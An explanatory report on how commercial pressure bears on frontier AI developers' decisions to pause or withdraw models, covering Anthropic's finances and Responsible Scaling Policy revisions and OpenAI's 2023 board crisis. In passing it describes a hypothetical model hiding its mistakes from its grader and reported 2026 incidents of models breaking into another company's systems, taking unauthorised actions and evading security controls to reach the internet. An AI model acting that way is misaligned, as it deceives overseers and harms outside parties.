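# Governance devices for keeping commercial pressure out of AI correction decisions

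## Why one commercial pressure can defeat several safety decisions at once

Frontier developers are the small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They test their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour before and after release. Occasionally a test reveals a problem serious enough that someone has to decide whether to stop. A correction decision is a developer's decision to halt training, delay or narrow a release, or withdraw, retrain or shut down a model because of a safety problem.

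A company might have to make three safety decisions about the same model. Halfway through training, testers find that the model has learned to hide its mistakes from the software that grades it, and the company halts the run until engineers understand why. Months later, the finished model gives a novice usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus, so the company delays the launch while it builds filters. A year after launch, the model turns out to leave security holes in the code it writes for customers, so the company withdraws it and moves everyone to an older version.

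All three decisions cost money. The halt leaves rented computers idle, the delay gives competitors time, and the withdrawal reduces sales. The people making these decisions are usually responsible for the company's finances too. Commercial pressure here means the incentives not to stop or slow down that come from revenue, investors, staff shareholdings, spending commitments and rivals. Companies and governments have devised ways to keep it out of correction decisions: pledges to pause, safety committees, a trust that elects directors, outside evaluators, agreements among rivals, and legal powers to stop a model. A company may be subject to several of these at once, and how much protection they give depends on whether they fail separately or together.

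### Where the pressure comes from

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides the most detailed figures because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about $184 million a day. If Anthropic withdrew one model, some customers would accept an older one, so the company would not lose all of this revenue, but it could lose much of it quickly. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, roughly 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use. Many contracts also let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice.

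Anthropic's costs are much harder to cut. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. At least $276.2 billion of that goes to three cloud providers whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Google is due $121.3 billion of it, Amazon $110.0 billion, and Microsoft the remaining $44.9 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic pays this money only as the providers deliver. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the sum due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 at $70.7 billion. Four quarters of revenue at the July-to-September rate would total about $68 billion, so revenue has to grow just to cover what Anthropic has already ordered. Kahn quotes the company telling investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

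Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale added about $117 billion. A pause of a few months would interrupt the growth its spending plan depends on, though it would not bankrupt the company. Executives can feel that pressure long before the company nears insolvency.

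Employees also have a financial stake in the share price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) puts their options and other equity at nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offer price of $83 a share, in a company of about 5,300 people. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives a figure of more than $40 million for the average employee, so a halt that cut the share price by a tenth would cost that person about $4 million on paper. The people who run the safety tests and write the risk reports are employees too. According to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each of the seven holds about 240 million shares. At the offer price, each holding is worth roughly $20 billion. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their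 private stake. But a lower share price would also shrink the gift, and a founder with plans for the money may mind that as much as a personal loss.

Some of the firms Anthropic pays also own part of it. After the share sale, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, in shares that carry no general vote. Anthropic (2026) announced that alongside the public offering it had sold another $26.0 billion of shares to Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, most of which already supply it with chips or computing capacity. Such an investor has two reasons to dislike a long halt, because its shares lose value and a customer that owes it a great deal becomes more likely to miss a payment. Suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw certain financing and what happens if rent goes unpaid. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show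 that any supplier has used them to press the company.

OpenAI was in a tighter financial position in 2025. It took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron revealed and the *Financial Times* verified. The newsletter article *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder in the company.

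Competition from rivals adds to this pressure. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Nolan suggests that cheaper competing models may be the reason. Growth slowed from about 144% in one quarter to 47% in the next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If he is right, falling behind for a few months was enough to slow growth. He also thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

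Company law gives Anthropic some room to resist commercial pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors' duty to balance these interests permits an expensive halt but does not require one.

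### Common-cause failure

Engineers who design reactors and aircraft face the same problem in hardware and call it common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several safeguards fail at once. They protect a critical function with several copies of a part because the copies will rarely all fail together, but that holds only while they fail for separate reasons. If three emergency generators share a basement, the other two can still run when one has a worn bearing, but a flood can disable all three. In 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

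The simplest way to quantify the risk of shared failure is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s. It splits each safeguard's probability of failure into a part due to causes that affect it alone and a part due to causes it shares with the other safeguards. Beta is the shared part as a fraction of the total.

Suppose a company has a safety team that can recommend a halt, a board committee that can delay a launch, and an outside evaluator who can publish a warning. Each fails to do anything useful in about 10% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.1%.

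Now suppose that most of the failures share one cause. On 8% of occasions, the launch matters so much to the company's finances that the safety team softens its advice, the committee defers to management, and the evaluator keeps quiet in the hope of another contract. On the other 92%, each safeguard fails independently only 2% of the time. Each safeguard still fails about 10% of the time overall (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.098), so an auditor who examined them one by one would not detect the shared cause. But the chance that all three fail together is now 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02³, or about 8%, which is eighty times as high as it would be if all their failures were independent. Beta is about 0.8 (0.08 / 0.098).

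| Case | Shared cause present | Each safeguard's separate failures | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | never | 10% | 0.1% |
| Shared cause added | 8% | 2% | about 8% |
| Separate failures halved | 8% | 1% | about 8% |
| Shared cause halved | 4% | 2% | about 4% |

Halving the probability of the shared cause halves the risk that all three safeguards fail. Making each safeguard half as likely to fail on its own, for example by training the committee better or hiring a better evaluator, changes that risk only in the sixth decimal place, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would help no more.

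The numbers are illustrative, because there is no good measurement of how often commercial pressure defeats a safety committee. A beta of 0.8 is far above the 0.1 or less that engineers usually assume for hardware. But the conclusion holds even with beta at 0.1, where three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together about 1.1% of the time, some ten times as often as if they were independent. The model is also crude because it treats the shared cause as either present or absent, when real pressure more often weakens people's resolve by degrees.

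### Five questions to put to any device

A device lowers the 8% only if it blocks a route by which commercial pressure reaches the decision. The pressure can act on the decider's own interests, the people above the decider, the facts the decider receives, or the freedom to do nothing. It can also come from competitors, and no internal rule binds them.

1. What does the decider lose by stopping? An executive whose wealth is in company shares pays personally for a halt, and a trustee with no shares does not. Jobs, reputations and future work in a small industry count here as well as money.

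2. Who can remove or overrule the decider? Someone with no financial stake is still exposed if people who have one can replace them. Formal authority may not settle the matter, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023 when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

3. Who controls the information? A committee cannot stop a model over a danger it never hears about. If management chooses which tests to run and which results to pass on, commercial pressure can do its work before the question ever reaches an independent person.

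4. Is action obligatory? Some findings only inform, and then somebody must still choose to act, with all the usual reasons not to. A trigger is a finding or event that obliges someone to act. It is worth little if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

5. Does pressure from rivals remain? A developer that stops alone loses customers, staff and technical ground to those that carry on. Only something that binds the rivals too, or makes up the loss, changes that.

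The first four questions deal mainly with pressure inside one company, and the fifth with pressure between companies. Removing one kind of pressure can leave the other in place. People with the power to halt a model may hold no shares, have permanent posts and see all the test results, yet still let the launch go ahead because they believe a less careful competitor would otherwise set the industry's pace. They regard the competitor as a safety consideration, so no rule about conflicts of interest will screen it out. An agreement among rivals can take away the fear of falling behind, but every signatory still has cloud bills and staff who own shares, which are reasons to interpret the agreement narrowly.

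Removing one of the two pressures can therefore achieve less than it seems to. If both occur on the same 8% of occasions, and either alone is enough to determine the decision, removing one still leaves commercial pressure determining 8% of decisions. How often the two overlap in practice is uncertain. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. This suggests that, at Anthropic at least, the pressure between companies would persist despite substantial internal reform.

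### The view that commercial pressure favours safety

Many people in business would reject the premise, arguing that customers pay for reliability, so a company that wants revenue will fix or withdraw a bad model without any special device. The contract terms that make Anthropic's income fragile support this argument, because a customer who can leave without notice can leave over a safety failure. Anthropic also depends on its own models. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, and Anthropic warned investors that misbehaviour by the models could undermine that work, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

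Anthropic has also accepted a commercial loss. It refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a security risk. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute may lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay, discusses the company's plans to go public alongside its call in June 2026 to keep open the option of pausing AI development. It rejects the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic had paid a real price for one of its safety positions that spring. Anthropic did pay that price, but the refusal limited what one customer could do. The company kept selling the same models to everyone else, and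 a correction decision would have interrupted those sales.

The argument from reliability holds for many faults. In the imaginary case above, customers would demand the withdrawal of a model that left holes in their code. They would have much less reason to demand a delay over the virus instructions, which endanger people who never bought anything, and they would probably never hear about the training run. Companies lose business over failures that customers can see and that harm those customers. Market pressure is weakest for a catastrophe, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however great the harm to others. Insurance does not close that gap. Anthropic warns in its own filing that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

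## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

A company that expects commercial pressure to weaken its judgement can try to decide in advance by making a pre-commitment. Before it knows what stopping will cost, it promises to stop if its tests reveal a stated danger. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to publish a pre-commitment for catastrophic risks, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic withdrew the policy's central promise in February 2026.

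### How a pre-commitment works

A company has to make the promise early, while it has no particular reason to refuse. The promise has to name a condition that other people can check, because otherwise the company can always deny that the condition has been met. Breaking the promise also has to be worse for the company than keeping it.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why that last requirement usually takes a second party. He argued that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits because people can then believe its promises. Nobody would lend to a borrower whom no court could force to repay. In later work he described a clinic in Denver that treated cocaine addiction. A doctor who was a patient there could write a letter to the state medical board confessing to drug use and leave it with the clinic, which would mail it if a random test found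 cocaine. The clinic had to hold the letter because a doctor who kept it at home could tear it up after a bad test.

Anthropic could largely revise its pledge on its own. Under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. The board does not need the trustees' consent.

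The main penalty for breaking the pledge was, by design, embarrassment. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected companies to work hard to avoid falling short of a standard they had publicly linked to safety. But a pause costs a company more as its sales grow, without a matching increase in the embarrassment of breaking the pledge.

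### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled the RSP on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for work with dangerous germs. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by the danger they posed. A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, its model at the time, was ASL-2, because it could give some information about weapons but too unreliably to help much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive on its own.

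Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic had to protect a model against theft before continuing to train it within a level, and to make misuse difficult before releasing it. Testers checked for warning signs during training. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build a more capable model but could not yet put the required safeguards in place.

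If a model had begun, halfway through training, to give a novice usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus, Anthropic would have classed it as ASL-3 and stopped training until the company's security could keep criminal groups from stealing the model. Anthropic would then have kept the model off the market until expert testers could find no catastrophic risk in it.

Anthropic measured danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a competitor's recklessness did not excuse it from the pledge. It explained in a footnote that counting rivals' models would invite a race to the bottom. The one exception, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, was that the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.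 In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called the pledge to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

The policy changed what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its researchers developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have become so resistant to misuse without the RSP, because the work needed many departments with other priorities to cooperate. He is less sure that the result justified the effort. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) judged the burden on its operations reasonable.

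By then it had revised the policy three times.

| Version | In force from | Main changes that bear on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards lag behind a model's abilities |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Signs of self-copying lead to more tests instead of stricter safeguards; wider exception for rivals' conduct |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current one |
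| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general pledge to pause; delay promised only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer wording that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
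| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic made two of the early changes just before the old wording would have taken effect. It dropped the promise to define ASL-4 tests about two months before it activated ASL-3, and excluded sophisticated insiders in the same month as the activation. It gave technical reasons for both, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels and that a novice seeking a weapon is more likely to trick a public model than to steal one with an employee's help. Those reasons may well be right, but the company was deciding whether to relax its own commitments shortly before it would have had to meet them.

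Anthropic also missed some of its own requirements. The lapses it found in the first year included finishing one round of tests three days late and omitting some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the testing interval from three months to six, so that testers would not have to rush.

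### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic does not promise to do alone.

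For the most advanced systems, Anthropic recommends much more for the industry than it commits to itself. Once AI can automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even the best-resourced governments could not steal or misuse the developer's models. This would probably require something close to Security Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its important development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish the findings. It does promise to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections for weapons that a person with basic scientific training could make. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even these commitments.

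An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its previous rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Version 3.4 clarifies that a steady or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

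In the first situation, Anthropic is ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A three-month lead would therefore lead to a delay of about three months at most. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has good safeguards. It will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at similar cost, but not necessarily to delaying while it does so.

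This leaves out the case in which several companies are equally advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic promises no delay in that case, where commercial pressure is strongest. It also promises none when it cannot tell which case it is in, because both duties depend on firm evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards. Karnofsky regards the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions, with little upside or downside.

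Anthropic offers more openness in place of the pledge. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead. If it justifies this largely by arguing that rivals pose the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out dated targets, which Anthropic calls public goals, not hard commitments. One was to find more ways around its weapons filters than all the participants in its public bug-hunting programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached that goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

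The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report when the report involves a highly capable model and its public version omits information that matters to the risk. The trust can also request a review of all or part of a report at other times, and that review may be private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can criticise a decision but not reverse it. In a public review, Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic has begun reviews earlier than it had to, some of them by METR.

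### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that danger depends on what all developers do. The company argues that if one stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that a pause would help rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company can call for a general halt more persuasively while it is winning.

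How far this holds depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose five developers each add the same amount of risk in a year. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total added risk falls by a fifth. The pause increases the total only if it causes the other four to raise their combined risk by more than 25%, which would be a large effect from one company's absence.

Now suppose that nearly all the risk depends on who first builds a system that people cannot control. If the chance of disaster is 2% when a careful company builds it first and 10% when a careless one does, a pause that lets the careless company go first multiplies the risk by five. Anthropic's argument is much stronger in this case, but it still assumes that Anthropic is far safer than the company that would overtake it, and that rivals would not use the extra time to improve their own safeguards. There are no good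 measurements of either.

The argument also leaves out a drawback of the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that some safety researchers have broken with the company over this, because they think it has pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. If they are right, a pause by the leader would remove some of the pressure on rivals to hurry.

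Events in 2026 provided a partial test. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that, after two incidents, it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents, a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round security controls to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

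On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks, with the option to extend the delay in January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him describing other delays. The company had postponed some launches until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

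Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise does not show that investors wanted a delay, since Amodei's essay contained other news and the postponed model was not yet earning anything. But a short pause by one company was plainly possible, and the largest rival had made similar ones. Karnofsky was thinking of a pause lasting years, which he thought Anthropic might need in order to protect models from state-backed thieves in time. The argument against pausing alone is persuasive for a halt that long, but it gives little reason to avoid promising a six-week pause.

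Anthropic has since made a new promise on that smaller scale. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones. The wait is a trial, and Amodei has suggested that a legal minimum might be 60 to 90 days. The condition is easier to recognise than the old capability thresholds, and the company knows roughly what the delay will cost.

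### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Any developer can argue that pausing while others continue would do harm, and Anthropic's main rivals have reserved the right to act on that reasoning. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

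Google DeepMind's reservation is broader. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

OpenAI starts with strict requirements and may lower them after a rival's release. Anthropic did the same under the second version of its RSP, but Williams and Freund observe that it now starts with looser requirements and promises to tighten them only if it has a clear lead or if other companies do more. The new arrangement can produce a deadlock, because no company has a duty to go first if each waits for strong evidence that all the others have good safeguards. Under the older arrangement, one careless release can give every other company a reason to lower its requirements. Developers have therefore begun to discuss slowing down together.

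### Whether Anthropic gave up the pledge because of its cost

Critics say Anthropic made the promise when dangerous models were years away and withdrew it when they were close. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said it was increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic's leaders also thought it reasonably likely that models would cross even higher thresholds within two years.

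Karnofsky denies that the company abandoned the pledge at the last minute. He had argued for the change since February 2025, and says the main reason was that the design was flawed. He also objects to treating every loosened promise as dishonourable, because a rigid rule can commit a company to something that turns out not to help. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

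His explanation nonetheless supports the critics' central point, that the pledge became unworkable because keeping it would have been very expensive. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", since a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced the company to stop. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But commercial pressure had reached the people measuring capabilities well before anyone had to decide whether to pause. When a company judges for itself whether it has crossed a line, a more severe penalty gives it more reason to find that it has not.

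Scientific uncertainty made this worse. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of helping novices make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A threshold that experts can dispute for that long is a poor trigger for a pause, because a company under pressure can find a plausible reason to say it hasn't been crossed.

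Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception for rivals, or dropped it and explained why. They think the last was best, because it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise on paper that the company will not follow. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and that no other frontier developer explained in such a structured way why it chose to proceed. They worry that disclosing high risk in a Risk Report will cause much less alarm than a pause would, and that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks by then, will copy the weaker commitments without the openness.

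They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pledge, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If informed observers believed this in 2025, the promise did little to reassure anyone. They also make a good case for honesty. But besides the three options they describe, Anthropic could have made a smaller promise and given someone else the power to enforce it.

### What would make a pledge binding

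A contract is the most direct method. A developer could agree with a charity or a public body not to train a model past a stated point until outside experts had approved the safeguards, and deposit money with a third party that it would forfeit if it went ahead without approval. Businesses already accept penalties for missing public goals. The Italian electricity company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed a carbon emissions target for 2023, which it did, and it had to pay the higher rate. That was a tolerable expense, but a penalty that could stop a frontier developer would have to be vastly larger. American courts may also refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

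A company could also write the pledge into its charter. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, changing a charter normally requires a vote of the shareholders as well as the directors, so a charter pledge would be harder for management to rewrite than a policy. But only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. They would be the first to lose money from a pause, so they are unlikely to sue for one.

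The third method is to require an outsider's consent before training or release can go ahead. This would deal with the problem Karnofsky describes, because the people judging whether a model had crossed the threshold would gain nothing from a launch. They would need access to the company's evidence and enough expertise to interpret it.

No public evidence shows that any frontier developer has bound itself to pause in one of these ways. OpenAI has come closest. Its October 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to keep a committee with the power to halt a release, but do not specify when the committee must use that power. California law now requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, but developers can still amend them.

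### The five questions applied to the pledge

The chief executive, Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. Both have a great deal to lose from a halt, since Amodei holds a co-founder's stake in the company and the officer is an employee. The RSP neither compensates them for a halt nor removes their interest in avoiding one.

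The board can overrule them. The trust can too when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, because Anthropic then needs the trustees' approval to proceed. This is the closest thing in the policy to an independent veto, but the board can remove it, since it only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

Access to safety information has improved since 2023. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report in full, staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic may not use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns in public. But Anthropic's own experts still run most of the tests and write the reports. Many of the employees who see the full reports, and so know enough to object, own shares that give them a financial reason to stay silent.

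Anthropic must act only in the two situations in the appendix, and it decides whether either has arisen. Its pauses in 2026 were voluntary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits on its pace, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Anthropic still faces pressure from rivals, and its policy now formally takes that pressure into account. In 2023 the company refused to treat a competitor's dangerous model as a reason to release its own, but it can now cite such a model in a Risk Report as part of its case for going ahead.

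## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee

Under Anthropic's pledge, the executives who would have to order a halt also judge whether one is due. OpenAI has put a second group above its executives. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a group of the foundation's directors formed in 2024, can stop the release of a model. Before that, the nonprofit's whole board had the final say. In November 2023 it used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, but he was back within five days.

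### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing, but kept it under the nonprofit's board. Investors could earn a capped return and had no vote in choosing the directors. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest about $13 billion, did not have a board seat.

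By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. None of the outside directors owned any part of OpenAI.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft's executives heard the news minutes before the public.

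Employees stood to lose a lot of money because of the dismissal. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. With Altman gone, the purchase might not go ahead.

Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

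On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal. The letter also complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was probably a correct statement of the directors' duties, since they answered to humanity and not to the business, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the business.

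Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of the software company Salesforce, became its chair, and the other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Thrive's purchase went ahead early the next year.

### How far the crisis bears on safety decisions

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the previous board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. The finding deserves some caution because the investigators were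 working for directors who owed their seats to Altman's return, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that people still dispute what drove the dismissal.

If the finding is right, the crisis did not test what happens when a board calls a model too dangerous, because the directors never produced worrying test results or asked anyone to delay a launch. If they had, some of the employees who signed the letter might have sided with them, since a fair number had joined OpenAI because they feared such dangers. The directors gave staff almost no information to judge by, and an employee could have signed out of loyalty to Altman or irritation, without considering the share sale. Dismissing a chief executive also threatens a company far more than delaying a launch by a month, so a board that failed to remove its chief executive might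 still be able to delay a launch.

Still, trust is harder to separate from safety than the summary implies, because directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's word have no sound basis for approving a release. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. The subject came up again in the spring of 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought over the company's turn towards profit. Former directors criticised Altman's honesty and integrity in their testimony, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. As Piedmont Exedra reported, he put this to an expert witness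 as something he expected to prove, so the exchange did not establish it. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

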